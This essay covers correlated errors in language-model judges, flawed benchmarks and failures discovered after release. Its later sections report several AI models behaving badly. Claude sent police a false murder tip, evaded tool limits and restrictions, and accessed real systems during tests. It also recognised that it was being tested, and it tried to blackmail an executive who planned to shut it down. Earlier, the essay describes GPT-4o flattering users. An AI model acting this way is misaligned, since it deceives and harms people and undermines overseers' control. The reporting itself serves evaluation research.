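If a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and marks answers correct only when they match its own, a perfect model scores 80% and a copy of the judge scores 100%. A weaker model scores 66% if it gets 60 questions right, 56 of which the judge also gets right, and shares ten wrong answers with the judge. The perfect model and the weaker one are 40 points apart in accuracy but only 14 points apart in the judge's marks.

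The model and the judge are also both wrong on six of the 100 questions, whereas they would both be wrong on two if their errors were independent.

### How often language models share a wrong answer

Developers often use language models as judges because human judging is slow and expensive. How well this works depends partly on how often models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap for more than 350 models, mostly using public records of their answers to multiple-choice questions.

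Two good models agree whenever both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On HELM, a leaderboard from Stanford, each question has three wrong options, so models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. On average, pairs of the 71 models there agreed 60% of the time. On a leaderboard from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, most questions have ten options and chance agreement is about 13%. Pairs of the 349 models there agreed 42% of the time.

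Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

Random choice is a low baseline, though, because some wrong answers are usually more tempting than others. Most people who get the capital of Australia wrong probably say Sydney, and they can make that mistake independently. So the 60% figure doesn't prove that the models' mistakes have a common source. But a judge that makes the same mistake will mark Sydney correct, whatever the source of the mistake.

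Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure of similarity, CAPA, that covers all the questions at once:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. A value of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent models would, and 1 means they agree completely. The measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that are 51% and 49% sure of the same answer count as nearly alike. Among 130 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, more accurate models were more similar, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers.

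### How model judges distort scores

Kim and colleagues also had the most accurate model from each company grade other models using its own answers as the answer key, as in the example of 100 questions. The judges tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves and underrate more accurate ones. Some especially overrated models from their own company.

Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when they had nine models mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. One judge, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family, passed 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of the answers from a larger model in Meta's Llama family. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the Llama model had scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

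Models that resemble a good judge might get higher marks simply because they are good models, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. Similarity still predicted the marks for every judge, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. This doesn't prove that similarity causes the favouritism. Testing that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which the researchers call an open problem. Still, the result suggests that a company can't get impartial marks just by barring models from marking their own answers.

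Similarity also affects how much a model learns from a weaker supervisor. Goel and colleagues trained student models on supervisors' labels for 15 language tasks, using 12 student-supervisor pairs. Students gained more when their errors were less like their supervisors' errors. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student. The supervisors were weak only in size, since they had already trained on the tasks and were about four points more accurate than the students at the start.

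The supervisor correctly answered some test questions that the student would have got wrong even after training on correct labels. When trained on the supervisor's labels instead, the student answered 42% of these questions correctly. Goel and colleagues conclude that the student learned something new from the supervisor, though lucky guesses may account for part of the figure. A supervisor with the same gaps as the student could not have taught it the answers to these questions.

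Newer judges also resemble one another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared several on collections of answers that people had already graded. On all seven collections with an ordered scale of grades, the judges agreed with one another more than with the reference grades. Errors in the reference grades may partly explain this, since human graders also make mistakes. Even so, agreement among five model judges gives a developer weaker evidence than five independent judgments would.

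A developer who knows how often a judge errs can correct its scores. Let $t$ be the share of correct answers that the judge passes and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it passes. If the model's true accuracy is $A$, the judge passes a fraction $q=At+(1-A)f$ of its answers, so

$$A=\frac{q-f}{t-f}.$$

In the example, $t=76/90$, $f=4/10$ and $q=0.80$, which gives the true accuracy of 0.90. But $t$ and $f$ depend on the model as well as the judge. For the weaker model, they are $56/60$ and $10/40$. If the developer measured these rates on the weaker model and applied them to the stronger one, the corrected accuracy would be about 0.80, almost the same as before the correction.

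Kim and colleagues therefore advise developers to measure these errors separately for each pair of model and judge, using known correct answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that accounts for the error rates when estimating accuracy and can let them vary between kinds of output.

### Shared errors or hard questions?

Researchers disagree about the extent of "monoculture", meaning how much more models agree than they would if they were independent. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the answer depends on choices the analyst makes. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the study of 350 models, so the paper partly reassesses his own work.

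The difficulty of the questions complicates that comparison. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. Half are easy, and both models always get them right. On the other half, each model in effect tosses its own coin. Each is right 75% of the time, so a calculation that ignores difficulty expects them to agree on $0.75^2+0.25^2$, or 62.5%, of the questions. They actually agree on all the easy questions and half the hard ones, which makes 75%. The similarity formula gives

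$$\frac{0.75-0.625}{1-0.625}=\frac13,$$

although the models have nothing in common except which questions they find easy. Hard inputs make separately written programs fail together for the same reason.

Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty with item response theory, which exam designers use. In its simplest form, the probability that model $j$ gets item $i$ right is

$$\sigma(a_i\theta_j+d_i),$$

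where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ reflects how hard or easy the item is, $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. The researchers estimated these values from the models' answers and then looked for any remaining agreement. On both leaderboards the excess shrank greatly, and some pairs of models now agreed slightly less than expected.

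Goel and colleagues had also considered difficulty, and found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. They concluded that difficulty doesn't explain why more accurate models are more alike. However, that conclusion is about how similarity changes with accuracy, while Jo and colleagues were mainly asking how much excess agreement there is overall.

Adjusting for question difficulty can also hide real correlation between models, because difficulty is estimated only from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models hardly seemed correlated, since a question that all of them missed counted as hard. When the researchers added models from other companies, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible description of the questions can explain away any pattern of agreement.

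They conclude that HELM can't settle the question, because its models may be too alike to reveal what they share. The Hugging Face models are more varied, and there they find some monoculture. These models fall into two clusters, which seem to reflect who made them rather than which subjects they are good at.

Excess agreement may be the wrong measure for a developer choosing a judge. Jo and colleagues treat each answer option as a separate item. If nearly every model picks the same wrong option, their method treats that option as hard to reject, so the shared misconception adds little to the measured excess. But a judge with the same misconception will still pass the wrong answer. The cause of the shared mistake matters more when the developer looks for a remedy. If models share a mistake because they share data, a judge trained on different data may catch it. If the question is hard for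 everyone, the developer needs a more able judge or a source outside the models.

Some of the shared "errors" are correct answers. HELM's questions come from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models on 5,406 multiple-choice questions. They found that the official answer was wrong on 63 of 69 disputed questions and the models' shared answer was right on 61.

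That is only about 1% of the questions, but it matters more as models improve. A model that scores 90% has about 540 apparent errors on a set of that size, and up to 61 of them, or one in nine, could be correct answers that other good models also give. This would make accurate models seem to share more errors than they do.

### Why more judges may add little

A developer with one unreliable judge might use ten and take a vote, but ten judges with similar errors are worth far fewer than ten independent ones. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of $N$ judges, they are worth roughly

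$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, applied this formula to copies of a small Llama model that bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of about 0.70, so ten of them were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, while a single copy was right 70.2% of the time. More copies wouldn't help much, because $N_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$, which here is about 1.43.

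Models from different families had an average correlation of 0.40, which would make ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Training on human preferences seems to increase the correlation. In the open model Tulu 3, it rose from 0.56 to 0.80 when developers trained the model to favour the better of two replies. The models were small by 2026 standards. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, so the correlations may be lower on ordinary questions.

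Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting website Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three work like a single forecaster with some noise.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The same outcome therefore enters every model's error. Imagine two people who choose unrelated probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, for events that happen half the time. Their errors would have a correlation of

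$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.04}\approx0.86,$$

even though their forecasts have nothing to do with each other.

All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared error. Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters were biased on the same topics as the models. This could mean that the models learned the bias from human writing, but the comparison covers only five topics.

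*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) offers a theory of when extra models help. Suppose several banks train lending models on the same records, which happen to include nobody from a small group of reliable borrowers. All the models may reject everyone in that group. Training again on the same records won't help, because nothing in them distinguishes the group. But if a model makes a mistake because of randomness in training, another run may get the case right. A developer with several judges therefore needs to know whether their mistakes come from missing data or from chance.

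Shared errors can do harm even if no single model is especially bad. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random, used it to rank the same applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people independently and at random. Some of those rejections were reasonable, since every firm used the same job description and some applicants were presumably a poor fit. But an applicant whom the models misjudge in the same way can't get around the error by applying to more firms.

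### Tests and answer keys that reject correct work

Automatic tests, like model judges, can be wrong, because the people who write them can require more than they meant to. SWE-bench Verified, for some time a standard measure of how well models fix software, contains 500 problems. Each pairs a description of a fault with tests from a human programmer's repair. The model is given the description and must write a repair that passes all the tests without seeing them.

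OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found that 59.4% of these problems, or 82, had serious faults in the tests or the description:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the repair. One set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working repair that used another name failed.
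- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things outside the task. One description covered a single fault, but the original programmer had fixed three at once, and the tests covered all three.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model kept failing, and faulty tests are a common reason for that. Still, 82 problems are about 16% of the 500, so a model that failed only those would score 83.6%. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the faulty tests may explain much of that slow progress.

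Three engineers had already independently reviewed each of the 1,699 problems from which OpenAI selected the 500, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* listed overly specific tests among the main faults to fix. The reviewers still missed some, perhaps because the original repair's choices seem natural to anyone who has seen it.

The faulty tests also gave an advantage to models that had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that parameter from the software's release notes. Remembering the original repair could therefore help a model pass tests that would reject a different repair that worked.

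For its audit, OpenAI picked problems that o3 often failed, so it was likely to find tests that reject correct repairs but unlikely to find tests that pass wrong ones.

Mathematics benchmarks often give a model judge the answer key, so the judge only has to decide whether two answers are equivalent. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, found that even this can be too hard. They cleaned up Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, and had two judges mark the answers of five strong models. The benchmark's own judge, Omni-Judge, and the second judge, GPT-5 mini, ranked the five models differently.

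The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements. Excluding cases where the dataset was at fault, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of them, usually because it treated equal expressions as different. In one case it rejected a fraction that differed from the answer key only in how far it was simplified. The judges also differed more on harder problems. For one model, the gap between their scores grew from about 3 points on the easiest problems to 12 on the hardest.

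The dataset was at fault in 14 of the 100 cases. One problem concerns pairs of positive integers $m$ and $n$ for which $mn-1$ divides $m^2+n^2$. The key lists four pairs, but GPT-5 gave a general condition that covers more, such as 9 and 2, which work because $9\times2-1=17$ divides $81+4=85$. GPT-5 mini followed its instructions to trust the key and rejected the answer. Omni-Judge, usually the worse judge, accepted it.

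### Telling a model's error from one's own

As a model improves, a larger share of its disagreements with an answer key come from errors in the key, so developers' natural tendency to suspect the model becomes less reasonable. Suppose the key is wrong on 2% of questions, independently of the model's errors. Leaving aside the rare cases where both are wrong, if the model is right 90% of the time, the key is wrong in about 16% of their disagreements. That share rises to half if the model is right 98% of the time, and to about 80% if it is right 99.5% of the time.

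A strong model can help people find errors in their own work. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI then had people review the problems thoroughly. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the new version addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. People made the final decisions, which is much easier when a model has already pointed out the suspected mistake.

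But in the example of 100 questions, a developer who checked all 20 rejections would find the 14 correct answers among them but miss the four wrong ones that the judge passed. So developers also need clean labels for a sample of the answers that pass.

Real outcomes are often the most independent source of such labels. AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a mistake to commentators, but the result of the game didn't depend on their opinion. But a single outcome is weak evidence, since rain doesn't prove that a forecast of a 30% chance of rain was wrong. Decisions can also prevent developers from seeing outcomes. A bank that rejects an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid the loan. If its model and its loan officers wrongly reject the same people, the mistake won't appear in the bank's records.

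Proof checkers give a faster answer and need no answer key. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved about two of Epoch AI's 68 open Erdős problems, a score of 3%. Unlike a model judge's marks, that score shouldn't include wrong proofs that looked convincing.

People still have to check the formal statements, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis. Epoch AI used AI to translate 18 of the 68 problems into Lean. The translations passed a first review, but Burnham warns that the team are not Lean experts and that errors may remain. If the model that solves a problem misreads it in the same way as the model that translated it, the proof will not reveal the mistake.

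If a result comes as an ordinary paper, people have to read it to check it. OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics preprints on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three less than a day later because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Three is the minimum number of flawed preprints, not an error rate, since hardly anyone could have read the whole collection carefully by then.

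Outside experts can judge work that has no measurable outcome or formal statement. They help most if they know something the developers don't and have no reason to defend the developers' choices. But adding experts doesn't guarantee sound judgments, as SWE-bench Verified shows. The later reviewers had an advantage because they could concentrate on problems that a strong model kept failing. Experts could focus their reviews this way elsewhere, as long as they also check some answers that nobody disputes.

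### Papers whose authors may not understand them

Reviewers in theoretical computer science now face more AI-assisted work than they can easily handle. *Explaining the New Policies*, from STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, warns that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. Its organisers thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable guess for 2027, but its public list later showed 1,665. In mathematics, Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April.

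STOC's call for papers for 2027 limits each author to five submissions. The papers are public and carry the names of their authors, who must be human and are responsible for the work. Each submission also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the result and the ideas behind it. Authors and reviewers may use language models, but authors must disclose any substantial use.

The video tests whether an author understands the proof, not whether the proof is correct. An author may explain a wrong proof fluently or be unable to explain a correct one. The policy document says that the committee is still mainly evaluating the paper, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Reviewers could therefore reject a correct, machine-checked solution to a famous problem if its authors understood only parts of it.

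That would be a poor way to decide what is true, but it makes more sense for a conference, where researchers come to learn from one another. A speaker who can't answer basic questions is of little use to the audience, even if the theorem is correct. Journals and databases that mainly record which results are true have less reason to adopt such a rule.

Allowing the use of language models carries a different risk. If an author and a reviewer consult the same model, it may approve its own mistake, and the favouritism that Goel and colleagues found suggests that a similar model might approve it too. STOC tells reviewers to evaluate the work themselves and to use models only as support. Because the submissions are public, people who use different tools, or none, can also look for errors. The organisers describe all these rules as experiments and will announce their first decisions under them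 on 1 February 2027.

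## Why blind spots often appear only after release

Even a perfect judge can mark only the cases that a test contains. Cases that are rare or missing in the training data are usually rare or missing in the test too, as with the sign-language app, so getting them wrong lowers the test score little or not at all. The team then fixes the failures that the test reveals, which raises the score and leaves a larger share of failures that the test can't detect. After release, users supply far more cases than any test, including the missing ones, and opponents may search for them, as they did with KataGo.

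### Rare failures and omitted ones

More testing helps against a rare failure but not against one that the tests leave out. A test can miss a rare fault by chance, just as a sample of clean labels can, and whoever marks the test may also fail to recognise it. If a fault appears in a fraction $p$ of test conversations and the marker recognises it with probability $r$, it escapes $n$ of them with probability

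$$(1-p\,r)^n.$$

Suppose a chatbot has a fault that appears in one conversation in 10,000, and the people marking the test conversations always recognise it. The probability that the fault never appears in 3,000 test conversations is $0.9999^{3000}$, or about 74%. If people have 100 million conversations with the chatbot after release, the fault will appear in about 10,000 of them. With 30,000 test conversations, the probability of missing the fault would have been about 5%.

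A test that finds no faults is weaker evidence than it seems. A developer who sees no fault in 3,000 conversations can be 95% confident only that the fault rate is below about one in 1,000. At that rate, up to about 100,000 of 100 million conversations after release could be faulty.

If the tests contain no case of the relevant kind, $p$ is zero and the fault is certain to escape, whatever $n$ is. For example, a test made up of single questions contains no three-week conversations, however many questions it has. The fault is also certain to escape if the markers make the same mistake as the model, because $r is then zero. Markers who recognise one fault in five would still miss the fault in the earlier example about 94% of the time.

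### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two models can get the same test score and still behave differently after release. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that do about equally well on held-out data. If the team looks only at the test score, arbitrary details such as the random seed determine which of these models it gets.

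Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, infected people pass on the disease at a rate $\beta$ and stay infectious for $D$ days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate

$$\beta-\frac1D.$$

Early data can reveal this rate but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. With $\beta=0.3$ and $D=10$, the growth rate is 0.2 per day, and with $\beta=0.7$ and $D=2$ it is also 0.2. But the largest share of the population infected at one time is

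$$1-\frac{1+\ln(\beta D)}{\beta D},$$

which is about 30% in the first case and 4.5% in the second. A test on held-back data from the early weeks can't tell a forecaster which to expect.

The same thing happens with real data. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predict the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so each model used a different selection of near-equivalents. The models did about equally well on British test data, but their results varied much more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.135, so the British test would have been almost no help in choosing the best model for people from other backgrounds.

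They also trained 50 copies of an image-recognition network that differed only in their random starting point. All the copies identified about 76% of ordinary test photographs correctly, but their accuracy varied many times more on deliberately pixelated ones. McCoy, Min and Linzen had found an even larger spread in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained 100 copies of a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another, and all scored about 84% on the usual test. On pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first doesn't imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

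Underspecification differs from a fault that improves a model's performance on the data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgeons' ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous, so using the ink improved the test score, and any well-trained copy would probably learn to use it.

If copies of a model trained from different random starting points disagree about some kind of case, the training data doesn't settle how to handle it. A developer can detect this disagreement without knowing the right answers. But comparing copies, like comparing supervisors, can't reveal a mistake that they all make.

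In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models on ordinary and altered data and often found that accuracy on one closely tracked accuracy on the other, which made the problem seem smaller. Teney and colleagues then found real datasets on which the two sometimes move in opposite directions, and argued that earlier surveys could have missed this because of the models they compared. These findings are compatible with those of D'Amour and colleagues, who compared models with nearly identical test scores. A model that is right 90% of the time will usually beat one that is right 60% of the time, even on unfamiliar data, but when scores are practically tied, they are a poor guide to which model will do better there.

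### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

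The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example with invented numbers illustrates how that can happen. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, training favours flattery when

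$$0.6(1-w)+0.9w>0.8(1-w)+0.6w,$$

which is when $w$ exceeds 0.4. Suppose that $w$ starts at zero and that each of three changes adds 0.15 to it. Any one or two of them leave the candid reply ahead, but all three together put the flattering reply ahead. A team that tested the changes one at a time would find nothing wrong.

OpenAI tested the combined update on prepared questions, called offline evaluations, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.

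OpenAI's expert testers also talked with the new version. Some said it felt slightly off, though their main worry was a change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers. It released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

By Sunday, staff monitoring early use could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

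Part of the cause was a shared assumption that users' immediate approval is a sign of a good reply. The new reward signal and the A/B test both relied on it, so the test was likely to favour the same flattery as the training. A larger A/B test would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the update. OpenAI said in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

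But people at OpenAI already knew about the risk of sycophancy, so it wasn't simply a blind spot. They had been discussing it in relation to GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. OpenAI also had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company had no test that could have given it a reason to stop the release.

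Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' judgment. That criticism is fair in this case, but OpenAI doesn't say how often testers feel uneasy about a version that turns out to be fine, so it is hard to know how much weight such impressions deserve in general. A specific test for sycophancy would have been more useful than a vague feeling, and OpenAI said it would add one. It also committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when test results look good.

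### A sepsis model at another hospital

OpenAI discovered its mistake within days because millions of people could see it, but doctors who use a model to predict illness may take years to learn how often it is wrong.

Epic, a large American supplier of medical-records software, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health-care organisations and reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

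Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the sepsis model by the time Wong and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

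One likely cause is the definition of a sepsis case. Epic's definition depended partly on what doctors had done, such as when they began treatment, while Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. The model could therefore score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis, and a held-out test with the same definition would count this as a success.

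A later study at Michigan by Kamran and colleagues (2024) supports this explanation. The model's AUC was 0.87 when they counted its scores throughout each patient's stay, 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and about the level of chance when they counted only scores from before the doctor first ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. A warning is of little use to doctors who have already begun to investigate.

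So Epic's model and its original test probably shared the assumption that doctors' actions show when sepsis begins. But patients also differ between hospitals. Lyons and colleagues (2023) studied the model at nine hospitals in one network and found that its accuracy varied considerably. Epic objected that the first Michigan study left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. In 2022, according to the health news site STAT, Epic changed its definition of sepsis, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own data first. These changes address both the shared assumption and the differences between patients.

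### Faces that disappeared into an average

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80% and 86% of the faces in two existing benchmarks, so Buolamwini and Gebru made a more balanced set from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries.

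Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), and added two companies that the first audit had not covered. The error rates were:

| Company | Lighter-skinned men, first audit | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, second audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
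| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |

Earlier benchmarks included few darker-skinned women. In one, they made up 4.4% of the faces, so an error rate of 34.7% on that group would add only about 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate. A developer could easily attribute that to blurry photographs. D'Amour and colleagues cite the audit as an example of a stratified evaluation, which reports a separate score for each group. Someone could have calculated these scores from the older benchmarks, though less precisely because the groups were small.

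The three companies named in the first audit reduced their error rates within months, while the two it had not covered still had high error rates. This suggests that the problem had persisted because developers weren't measuring it. The second audit used the same photographs as the first, though, so some of the improvement may be specific to those photographs.

A shared assumption about whose faces to include in training data is a likely cause. Five companies, one of them Chinese, made errors in the same direction, so any single team's lack of diversity is a poor explanation. The companies had not published their training data, so this is an inference. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 programs that match faces rather than guess gender. Many produced far more false matches for East Asian faces than for white ones, but some programs developed in China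 did not. Developers in different countries probably trained on different faces.

### Agents on the live internet

An AI agent can do harm before release if its developer tests it on the live internet. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder during an automated test in which it invented and carried out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which Claude said it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched "the description", although the page it was working on contained no description.

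Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and by most accounts told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not noticed the tip either, because their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. So a failure can go unnoticed even in the real world. Users could recognise flattery, but nobody at the police department had a reason to suspect that a discarded tip came from an AI model.

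The test's instructions prohibited Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting other forms. The people who wrote the list had considered several ways to cause harm on a website, but apparently not that someone might believe what Claude submitted in a form. No public evidence shows whether the whole team shared this blind spot or one person wrote the list in a hurry.

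Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, getting data without a required token or fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact and attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop.

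Anthropic already knew about that tendency, so it is better described as a rare failure than as a blind spot. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's monitoring of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which found that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. A rate just under one in 10,000 would still produce thousands of cases in 100 million outputs.

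A shared false assumption did contribute to a more serious group of incidents. In four cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner, Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and had access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with the partner.

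The first search for such incidents was also incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company examined about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had used AI agents to find the transcripts quickly, and they missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these tests in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident from January.

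Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The wider search is much more convincing because it didn't depend on anyone's assumptions about which tests were online. But Claude was reviewing the behaviour of Claude models, so it may have failed to flag mistakes that it would also make.

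The false belief about internet access explains only part of what happened. Anthropic also found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it was sometimes willing to do harm to complete a task. A more careful model would have stopped when the evidence contradicted its instructions.

Models can also make the opposite mistake, or correctly notice that they are in a test. Willison quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which describes tests built from many variants of three extreme scenarios. The model often wrote that it thought it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations. A test can therefore mislead even if its cases closely resemble real ones, because the model may recognise the test and behave differently.

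### Whether such errors appear only after release

By definition, a team's own checks can't reveal its blind spots, so these blind spots often appear only after release. But outsiders can find them before release if the team lets them look. Stress tests can also reveal problems before anyone uses a model, as D'Amour and colleagues showed with their pixelated photographs.

The public record makes discoveries after release look more common than they are, because companies seldom write about faults that they found and fixed before release. Suppose a company's models have 100 serious faults. The company catches 80 before release and publishes four of them, and outsiders find ten of the remaining 20. The record then contains 14 faults, and 71% of them were found after release, although only 20% of all the faults were still present at release.

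Some companies do publish such findings. In one test, Anthropic gave Claude control of an email account at a fictional company. Claude learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it tried to blackmail him. Anthropic reported this in the model's system card, so nobody had to discover the failure in use.

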